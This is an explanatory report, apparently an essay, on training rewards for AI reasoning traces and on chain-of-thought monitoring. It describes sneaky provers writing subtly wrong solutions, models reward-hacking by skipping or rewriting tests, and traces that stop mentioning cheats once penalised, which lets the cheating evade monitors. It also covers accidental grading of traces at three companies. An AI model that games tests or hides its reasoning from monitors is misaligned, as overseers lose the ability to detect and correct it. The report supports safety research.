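| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Seeing the trace led the weakest judge to accept almost every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more answers with the trace, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong. But it also rejected nearly half of the correct answers, and the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers narrowed from 62 percentage points to 48. Of these four judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

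Scepticism about a small model's traces also did not extend to those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Every judge accepted more answers with DeepSeek-V3.1's traces than without them. Tu and colleagues suspect that these traces looked plausible even when the answers were wrong.

They then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's traces, such as the length of the Earth's orbit around the Sun. When the statements came at the start, the pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 91.0% to 61.0% with Qwen3-8B as the judge. Since the answers were the same and the added statements were true, the judges were penalising the break in flow.

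If a company rewarded traces with judges like these, a model could score higher by writing a smoother trace than by reasoning better. Abandoned attempts and odd digressions would lower its score, although developers use them for debugging and safety monitors may need them. This is an inference from how judges read traces, since Tu and colleagues trained no model on the verdicts. Hiding the trace from the grader removes that direct incentive, but habits rewarded in the reply could still spread to the trace because the same network writes both.

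## Training for answers that a weaker checker can follow

Approval-based training gives a convincing wrong answer the same reward as a right one. An alternative is to reward a solution when a reader who knows less than the model can tell whether it is right. This is a stricter requirement than DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, which measured only the share of words in the target language.

### The prover-verifier game

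In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to write checkable solutions to grade-school maths problems. One model, the prover, writes the solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

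The game aims for two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. To approach both, the researchers repeated these steps for several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds as well.
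2. The prover solves a separate set of problems, with a prompt that tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and a sneaky prover for wrong ones.
3. The sneaky prover's solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so tricks that worked in one round work less well in the next.

A program checks solutions against the correct answers. Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the verifier's examples change.

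In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reproduces two sneaky solutions. The first-round solution sets up every step correctly but gives 5 × 9 as 36. The third-round solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its multiplication is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

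The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others for the same problem. Let d be the verifier's score for the solution minus the average score for the group:

Reward = d if d > 0 and the solution fits the role; −d if d > 0 and it does not; −1 if d ≤ 0

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. The first earns 1.5 if it is right, the second earns −0.5 if it is wrong, and the third earns −1 even if it is right. An unconvincing right solution can therefore earn less than a mildly convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspected that the helpful and sneaky provers had drifted apart in style, so the verifier could recognise each prover's style instead of finding mistakes.

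### What happened to the human checkers

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. The solutions came from the original model, the helpful prover, and a model trained only to get the right answer.

The model trained only for correctness began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people took longer to judge them and made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. Some of these errors may be due to length rather than confusing reasoning, since longer solutions are harder to read in 45 seconds.

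People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The game therefore preserved legibility while the prover's accuracy rose, but did not make solutions easier to check than at the start.

The evidence on the sneaky prover comes from a smaller pilot, in which ten people had a minute per solution. They caught most of its early mistakes but became less accurate in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made people more accurate, though, so the decline fits the idea that tricks that fool a small model also fool people. This makes a small model a more credible stand-in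 for a human checker, but it also means the game produces a model skilled at writing subtly wrong solutions.

The same pilot included a version without roles, in which the prover earned reward just for convincing the verifier. This resembles approval-based training, except that the verifier learned from the prover's mistakes after each round. Human accuracy did not change significantly.

### The accuracy lost

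*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's improvement as half of what training for correctness alone would have brought. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss in accuracy a "legibility tax".

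For a user, the helpful prover's lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of easier checking. On 100 problems, the more accurate model makes 20 mistakes and the helpful prover makes 40, so the helpful prover's mistakes would have to fool readers half as often to leave the same number undetected. If the near-doubling of readers' errors that OpenAI measured applies to wrong solutions in particular, both models leave roughly the same number of undetected mistakes, but the helpful prover gives users 20 fewer right answers.

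Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and another write the explanation, to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training one model to do both. Kim and Lee tried this with small open-weight models. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier without changing the answer. A "sneaky" translator, which knew the right answer, tried to make wrong answers convincing.

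The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.9%. A single model trained in roughly the original way reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this model could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain much of the gap. They did not test the translations on people.

The translator does much the same job as the models that summarise traces for Claude and Gemini customers, but it is rewarded in training for text that helps a checker. It still writes its explanation after the solver has reached an answer. Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, but this doesn't measure whether the explanation matches how the solver found that answer.

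The translator also has to defend the solver's answer when that answer is wrong. The training reward penalizes a highly convincing defence, but it penalizes an unconvincing one more. With four translations per problem, a translation that the verifier scores below average earns −2, while even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer earns no less than about −1.7.

### REMUL: reasoning that other models can continue

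Kirchner's game rewards solutions that help a checker judge the answer. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, instead reward a reasoning trace if other models can pick it up partway and reach the same answer. Their method, REMUL, trains a "speaker" as follows:

1. The speaker writes a trace and an answer.
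2. A program cuts the trace after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three different "listener" models read the question and each partial trace, then continue to an answer without seeing the speaker's.
4. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, whether or not that answer is right.
5. Separate fine-tuning on correct answers restores accuracy. It scores only the answer's tokens, so it does not directly reward any wording in the trace.

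The researchers trained on 1,250 questions and tested on four other sets of reasoning problems. The table gives averages over those four sets for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, calculated from the published results.

| Training | Accuracy | Hints disclosed | Early-answer score | Added-mistake score | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 | 91.1 |
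| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 93.2 |
| Disclosing hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 | not reported |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 94.1 |

The hint column shows how often, among answers that changed after a hint, the model cited the hint as the reason. The early-answer score is higher if the model needs more of its trace before it can answer correctly. The added-mistake score is higher if errors inserted into the trace damage the final answer more. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and high scores suggest the model relies on its trace.

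REMUL improved slightly on the original model on every reported measure. Rewarding listener agreement alone improved the faithfulness measures more but reduced accuracy by 3.2 points. Combining listener agreement and correctness in one reward worked badly because the correctness part stopped improving during training.

Training only for correct answers lowered legibility by 2.1 points. The effect was far milder than in Kirchner's model, but the scores came from another language model, gpt-oss-20b, not people. REMUL's traces also contained fewer phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", a change that may please casual readers more than developers debugging.

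The model trained to disclose hints disclosed far more of them than any other model, but its early-answer and added-mistake scores fell below the original model's. It had learned to do well on the hint test without relying more on its trace, which is why one measure is not enough. REMUL's training did not include hints, so its smaller gain on that test is better evidence of a general improvement.

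Even so, listener agreement does not show that a trace is faithful. In the invoice example, listeners who continue the invented addition would also get 110, so the trace would earn full reward. In Jia and colleagues' terms, REMUL rewards a trace for being sufficient but not for being necessary. Listeners also see the question, so if it is easy, they may agree with the speaker whatever the trace contains.

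### Other attempts to reward faithfulness

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded necessity more directly and found no measurable improvement. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Its reward was:

Reward = 1 × (1 + 0.3 × D) for a right decision, and 0 for a wrong one

D is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed its decision, and 0 otherwise. After training, the decisions depended no more on the reasoning than before. Decision quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.536 for the original model, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone and 0.549 with the added reward. These differences were no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

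Mendi and Bent think the reward measured the wrong thing. Without any reasoning, this model spoke at nearly 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so cutting the reasoning short could change a decision just by making the model more likely to speak. When they replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. A model could therefore earn the reward by depending on having a block of reasoning, whatever was in it.

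Its explanations nevertheless looked better. The share that named the right kind of reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error, rose from 38% to 47%. The researchers' tests did not support the idea that its reasoning had become more faithful, although a reader might infer this from the improved explanations.

The experiment used one small model and synthetic conversations, so a better-designed reward might still work. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several traces for each question, ranked them by one measure of faithfulness, and trained models to prefer the best. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved. But when they trained on one of four measures that work by altering the trace, the other three improved in only 96 of 144 cases.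 Training models to react to inserted mistakes often also made them react more to harmless paraphrases, which counts as less faithful.

The most reliable training target in Sun and colleagues' experiments was harder to compute. It involves making the model unlearn the knowledge behind a single step and checking whether its answer changes. Training on this measure improved the trace-altering measures and a related one in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues stress that all these measures are proxies, since nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare with the trace.

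In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) required only that the trace and the final answer agree in models that answer questions about images. Training for accuracy weakened even this agreement. Rewarding the model only when the answer was right and the trace agreed with it helped to preserve it. They then mixed in captions and opening lines of reasoning that were sometimes true and sometimes misleading. They hoped the model would learn to check these against the image, but it learned to follow the true ones, which were an easy source of reward.

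Like Mendi and Bent, Zhao and colleagues also found that results varied widely between training runs. REMUL's gains of two or three points would be more convincing if they held up over many runs.

### What a company would pay, and for what

Kirchner's game and REMUL's final step both need questions with known answers. School maths has many, but a company cannot easily supply right answers for business advice or a letter to a landlord. It could train on maths and hope that the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to other tasks, but Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it does.

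The verifier also has to be the right size. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution to the problem about Shawna's father concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Some newly trained attackers could fool even the main experiment's verifier until the fourth round, while a verifier ten times larger resisted them after the first. A company has to choose a checker that is hard to fool but still weak enough to stand in for its customers, who differ widely in what they can follow.

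The drawbacks depend on the method. Kirchner's game reduced accuracy. A translator avoids this but adds a second model to every request. REMUL needs nine extra continuations for each training trace, but after release only the speaker has to run.

None of these studies tested whether customers would notice the benefit, and the reading experiments suggest that a satisfaction survey could fail to detect it. Only customers who check the answers benefit. A customer who finds a mistake avoids some harm but has also seen the product fail, so they may rate it lower than a customer who accepted the same wrong answer.

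## Grading the trace itself: one experiment and several accidents

REMUL scored a trace by what other models could do with it. A company could also score the wording of a trace and take away reward when the text looks bad. OpenAI tried this in an experiment in March 2025 and advised other developers against it. Since then, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported accidentally letting some of their graders read traces.

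### Catching cheats with and without the trace

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues watched one of OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models during training. The model had to change code until it passed all of its automated tests. It found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and causing the tests to be skipped.

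The researchers asked GPT-4o, a weaker programmer than the model it was checking, to look for cheating. In one condition, GPT-4o saw only the model's actions and final output. In the other, it also read the raw trace. The researchers ran a simple text search for the two tricks to identify the runs that had used them.

| Trick | Caught without the trace | Caught with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
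| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The trace helped because the model often wrote down its plan, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack", according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). Reading the trace did not make GPT-4o much more prone to false alarms. With the trace, 77% of the runs it flagged contained one of the two tricks, compared with 81% without it, and some of the other flagged runs contained cheating that the text search did not cover.

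### What happened when OpenAI penalised the trace

If a monitor can recognise cheating this well, a developer might want to use it as a grader. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced model. To measure cheating exactly, they made the tests editable but told the model in the prompt not to edit them. They counted a run as cheating if its code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

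Without a penalty, cheating increased steadily during training. GPT-4o, which now read only the trace, recognised almost all of the cheating by the halfway point. The researchers then trained the model again, this time rewarding it only if the tests passed and GPT-4o found no sign of cheating in the trace.

With the penalty, the model solved more problems honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o now caught almost none of it. In one example, the model writes a trace in which it considers several causes of a faulty counter, double-checks a few of them and proposes a fix. It then rewrites the test to pass whatever the code does.

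Early in training, the penalty had only benefits. The researchers used GPT-4o to screen the model's solutions, and about a quarter of the way through training, cheating solutions started getting past it much more often. A developer who saw this could stop training in time. OpenAI could see it because it had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. But developers usually have no such program, which is why they want a monitor.

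Someone who looked at the model's edits as well as its trace would have noticed many of these cheats. Baker and colleagues also expect more complicated cheats to be harder for a model to carry out without writing down its reasoning. Their result shows that a trace can become useless to a monitor while the cheating continues, but not that this would happen for every kind of misbehaviour.

OpenAI recommended against strong pressure on traces. It suggested that companies wanting to show customers something presentable have a separate model write a summary, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do. Baker and colleagues pointed out that this may not fully protect the trace. If the summary influences customers' votes on a response, training the reasoning model on those votes also favours the trace behind the summary. Baker and colleagues did not test how strong this effect would be. To prevent it,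 a company would have to keep such votes out of the reasoning model's training.

### When a reward on the trace does damage

In March 2026, Kaufmann and colleagues sorted rewards on a trace into those that agree with the task reward, those that are independent of it, and those that conflict with it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites them for the finding that conflicting rewards can obfuscate the trace, so that it no longer reveals what the model is doing.

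A reward on the trace agrees with the task reward if the trace a model would write for the task reward alone already scores well, so there is nothing to hide. The trace reward is independent if it concerns a feature that makes no difference to the task, such as whether the steps have numbers. The model can then earn it without changing what it does. The two rewards conflict if the reasoning that earns the task reward loses points for its wording. In that case, the model can score higher by keeping the behaviour and changing the text.

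OpenAI's penalty created a conflict because cheating passed the tests. Suppose an honest attempt passes 30% of the time. Cheating always works if the model first writes out a plan, and works 90% of the time if it doesn't. The average rewards would be:

| What the model does | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheats and writes out the plan | 1.00 | 0 |
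| Cheats without writing out the plan | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without the penalty, cheating openly earns the most reward, and a monitor can see it in the trace. Adding the penalty makes it more rewarding to cheat without mentioning it. But if a cheat were so complicated that it worked only 10% of the time without a written plan, honest attempts would earn the most, and the penalty would have the effect the developer wanted. The same penalty can therefore reduce some cheating and remove the evidence of the rest, which is roughly what happened in OpenAI's experiment.

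Repairing the tests avoids the problem, because cheating then earns no reward whether or not the trace mentions it. OpenAI did this with its more advanced model, and the two tricks soon disappeared. Baker and colleagues thought that even these repairs might put very slight pressure on the trace, though they had seen no evidence of it. Their reason was that the team could repair only the faults it had found, and it had found some of them by reading traces.

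### Politeness, readability and alarming content

A reward for politeness in the trace would usually be independent of the task, since a model can solve an equation just as well without calling the question stupid. But some Gemini users valued the raw trace because it contained criticism that the reply left out. If graders prefer replies that praise the user's work, and another reward penalises unkind remarks in the trace, the two rewards conflict over a sentence like "this essay has no argument, but stay positive". The model can earn both by leaving that sentence out of the trace and still praising the essay.

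DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that it was close to independent of the task. A broader reward for readability could conflict with the task more often. If readers dislike false starts but the model needs them to find the answer, it has to give up either some of the readability reward or some accuracy. Rewarding short traces is risky for a similar reason. Baker and colleagues warn that penalising length could lead a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

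A readability score can also favour an unfaithful trace, such as the one in the invoice example that describes an addition the model never performed. Copying the printed total earns the task reward whenever that total is right, so the readability score affects only the explanation that accompanies the copied number.

Penalties for alarming content are the most likely to conflict with the task, but they don't always do so. If a model lists a poison's ingredients in its trace before refusing to help, it doesn't need the list in order to refuse, so removing the list hides no misbehaviour. Penalising a plan to rewrite a test looks like the same safety policy, but if rewriting the test earns reward, the penalty teaches the model to leave the plan out of its trace.

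A developer therefore can't classify a penalty from the forbidden words alone. It also has to know whether the task reward favours the behaviour those words describe, and often it doesn't. If OpenAI had known about every flaw in its tests, it would have fixed them. A company that wants inoffensive traces could add a seemingly harmless penalty to thousands of tasks and create a conflict in every task whose grader has an undiscovered flaw.

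### Google's shortcut penalty

The training errors that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 were accidents. The causes were technical, except in one earlier case at Anthropic that involved miscommunication. The errors show what can happen when a grader reads the trace, whatever the reason, but they are not evidence that any company graded traces to please customers.

Google's accident provides the clearest measurements. A penalty for taking shortcuts had been acting on a model's written reasoning as well as its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and did not contribute to any production model. The passage, quoted in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives three changes over the course of training:

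- Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The other figures suggest that the model still admitted to most of its shortcuts, despite the 61% fall in hacking terms. If it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise means it took 126 by the end, then unmentioned shortcuts increased from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the 61% fall must then reflect fewer hacking terms per shortcut. A monitor could still have caught most of the shortcuts, but someone who judged the training by the vocabulary of the traces would have wrongly thought that shortcuts were becoming rare.

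In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the pressure on the trace caused the fall, although two runs can differ by chance. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

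Google's accident left far more evidence in the traces than OpenAI's experiment did. In OpenAI's experiment, GPT-4o went from catching nearly all the cheating to catching almost none, whereas the traces from Google's model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. The runs differed in too many ways to say why, but a penalty applied to the trace deliberately is presumably stronger than one that affects it by accident.

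### Anthropic's repeated exposures

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given its reward code access to the model's traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating software through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

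In some cases the reward code included preference models, which imitate people's judgements. Of the accidents, this came closest to training a trace on human taste. If a preference model scored a reply higher because the reasoning before it read well, training would have favoured that style of reasoning. Anthropic does not say whether this happened, and says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning.

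When Anthropic's researchers replaced Mythos Preview's trace with a paraphrase, the model solved maths problems just as well, so it was not storing hidden information in its choice of words. But this test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase also leaves out whatever the trace left out. Anthropic claims only that if Mythos Preview does not discuss a topic in its trace, it is probably not reasoning about that topic in many successive steps, not that the trace is complete.

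Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. In the more recent one, another technical error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders saw Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic's staff had no clear shared understanding of whether they were trying to prevent this.

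Redwood argues that the larger error should have been easy to find. It suggests that one person could have read 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of samples contained a trace, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

If only 0.01% of samples were affected, the same check would find the fault about 1% of the time. A program could look for rare faults by changing only the trace and seeing whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It guesses that many teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it calls this wild speculation.

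Redwood also thinks Anthropic had given this low priority because its safety case did not depend much on reading traces. The criticism is fair, but Anthropic chose to disclose an error that outsiders could not have discovered from summaries or the model's replies.

### OpenAI's accident and the outside review

Redwood had praised OpenAI in the same article for apparently keeping its traces out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake with several models in the GPT-5 series. It had found graders with access to traces by running a new detection system on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks during training.

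OpenAI investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research before publication and added information Redwood asked for. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the two main pieces of evidence.

OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the trace with scores from graders that could not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders without the trace whose prompts were worded slightly differently, so seeing the trace made no measurable difference to the rewards. OpenAI also tested monitorability before and after the affected training, using tasks in which a monitor tries to predict the model's behaviour from its trace. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it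 did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. He estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern he would have had about deploying these models after learning of the error. The evidence is strong against a large, general effect but weaker against a small, specific one.

As an illustration, he imagines that in 0.1% of the affected runs, the trace mentions a dangerous goal, such as gaining power, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those runs. That would be:

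1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all runs, or 15 in a million

(The review's figure of 1.5 in 10,000 is ten times too high.) Comparing graders would never detect this. If two graders without the trace disagree 3% of the time just because of their wording, even an effect on 1% of scores would be indistinguishable from that noise. The general monitorability score might not change either, because the model would still write openly about everything else.

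Training uses so much data that it could still teach the model not to mention such goals. The reviewer guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 15 in a million is 150 million tokens. If the trace had affected 1% of the grader's scores, the figure would be 1.5 billion. He thinks this is plausibly more training than almost any study of how quickly traces become less informative has used. OpenAI knows the real amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

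OpenAI had run experiments to find out how much pressure it takes to change a trace. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and several properties of the trace, such as how confident it sounded, did not change substantially. The reviewer found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested. But a rare admission of a dangerous goal might disappear much faster than the trace's tone changes, and he wanted OpenAI to test for that.

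He thought there was about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even if it had, he expected the models' traces to reveal any attempt to do something damaging. More importantly, OpenAI would lose evidence about what kind of model it had built, and later models trained on that model's output might inherit the problem.

Readers' trust in OpenAI also affects how convincing the investigation is. The reviewer called its argument very reasonable if readers assume the missing details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume OpenAI selected the evidence to reassure them. Some of the missing information may be harmless. For example, OpenAI's staff told him they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not explain why.

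### Rewards that never touch the trace

A company's traces may become less informative even if it never shows them to a grader. Redwood's reviewer thought two other influences could easily matter more than OpenAI's accident. Models sometimes learn from the output of earlier models and may pick up uninformative traces from them, and training on the final output can also change the trace. He therefore advised campaigners and company staff not to focus too much on keeping traces from graders.

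Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks the second influence is already at work in Claude. He thinks Claude's traces reveal less of its reasoning than those of OpenAI's models, and he attributes this largely to how Anthropic trains Claude, though not mainly to the accidents. He suspects that Claude does not distinguish strongly between the trace and the reply, and sometimes does its thinking in the reply. Rewards for a polished reply could then carry over to the trace. His guess does not come from an experiment.

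Yan and Hewitt tested a different way that rewarding outputs can leave traces uninformative. They trained three open-weight models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but replies were rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Claude. In the third, it had to write a correct program, but was rewarded only if the program passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained other copies with rewards that matched the instructions, and no grader scored the traces in either group.

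A monitor then read the instructions and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing some other aim. Its score was:

Score = (share of traces flagged after flawed rewards) × (share of traces not flagged after correct rewards)

A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The table gives averages over the three models, calculated from the published results, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor.

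| Task | Broke the instructions, correct reward | Broke the instructions, flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Judging responses | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Programming | 14% | 62% | 0.17 |

On the word-limit task, a model could reason about keeping its answer short and then write an answer three times too long. Across all tasks, when an output broke the instructions, the monitor flagged the preceding trace only 18% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models reasoned mainly about what the prompt asked for, while training changed what they did.

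According to their paper's title, flawed rewards degrade monitorability, but the scores mostly stayed low as the misbehaviour increased, so there was little monitorability to degrade. The rewards were also unusually perverse, since a company would rarely reward a model for breaking every word limit. In Google's comparison run, where only the trace's visibility had changed, mentions of hacking did not fall. Output rewards therefore don't always make traces less informative, but keeping graders away from traces clearly doesn't guarantee that they will be informative.

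Yan and Hewitt found a partial remedy that does not grade the trace. Another model compared outputs with high and low rewards, inferred what the reward seemed to favour, and wrote a description that the researchers added to the prompt during training. The real aim then appeared in the traces much more often. One included the line "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a more direct method, training models to write traces that help a monitor predict their behaviour. This substantially restored traces that earlier training had made less informative, and also improved some undamaged ones. In Kaufmann's terms, the outcome should depend on whether writing a more informative trace lowers the model's task reward.

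### How well models can control their traces

One reason to think accidental grading has done limited damage so far is a study OpenAI published in March 2026, two months before it disclosed its accident. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on controllability, the ability to follow instructions about how to write their traces. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with a rule for the trace, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. The models followed the rule between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often kept breaking the rule after noting in the trace that they were doing so.

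Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning made them worse. For one small open-weight model trained on maths, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

A low score could limit the damage because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem, as DeepSeek's did. If it produces the rewarded kind of trace 0.1% of the time, only 1.6% of problems will have at least one such trace, so a weak or occasional reward has few such traces to strengthen. If it does so 15.4% of the time, 93% of problems will have at least one.

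This argument explains why a trace won't suddenly take on an unnatural style better than it explains why the trace will keep mentioning everything important. In the hint tests, models already left things out without being told to. At the start of training, Google's model didn't mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took, so the penalty had plenty of omissions to reinforce. OpenAI also warned that direct pressure on a trace could make it less informative even if the model scored low on controllability.

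The scores may be partly an artefact. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that models tend to begin their traces with the same few stock phrases, which accounts for some of their failures to follow a rule. They also found that adding or restyling text is a separate skill from leaving something out. Across 12 models, those better at adding and restyling tended to have more informative traces, while those better at leaving things out often had less informative ones. A single average score can therefore hide how good a model is at leaving things out.

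Newer models also have more control over their traces than those in the March study. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, and that Gemini models in general have more than OpenAI's. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its trace far more often than any model in the March study. If poor control helped protect earlier models' traces from the effects of accidental grading, a company that accidentally graded traces while training a model like Astra could not count on that protection.
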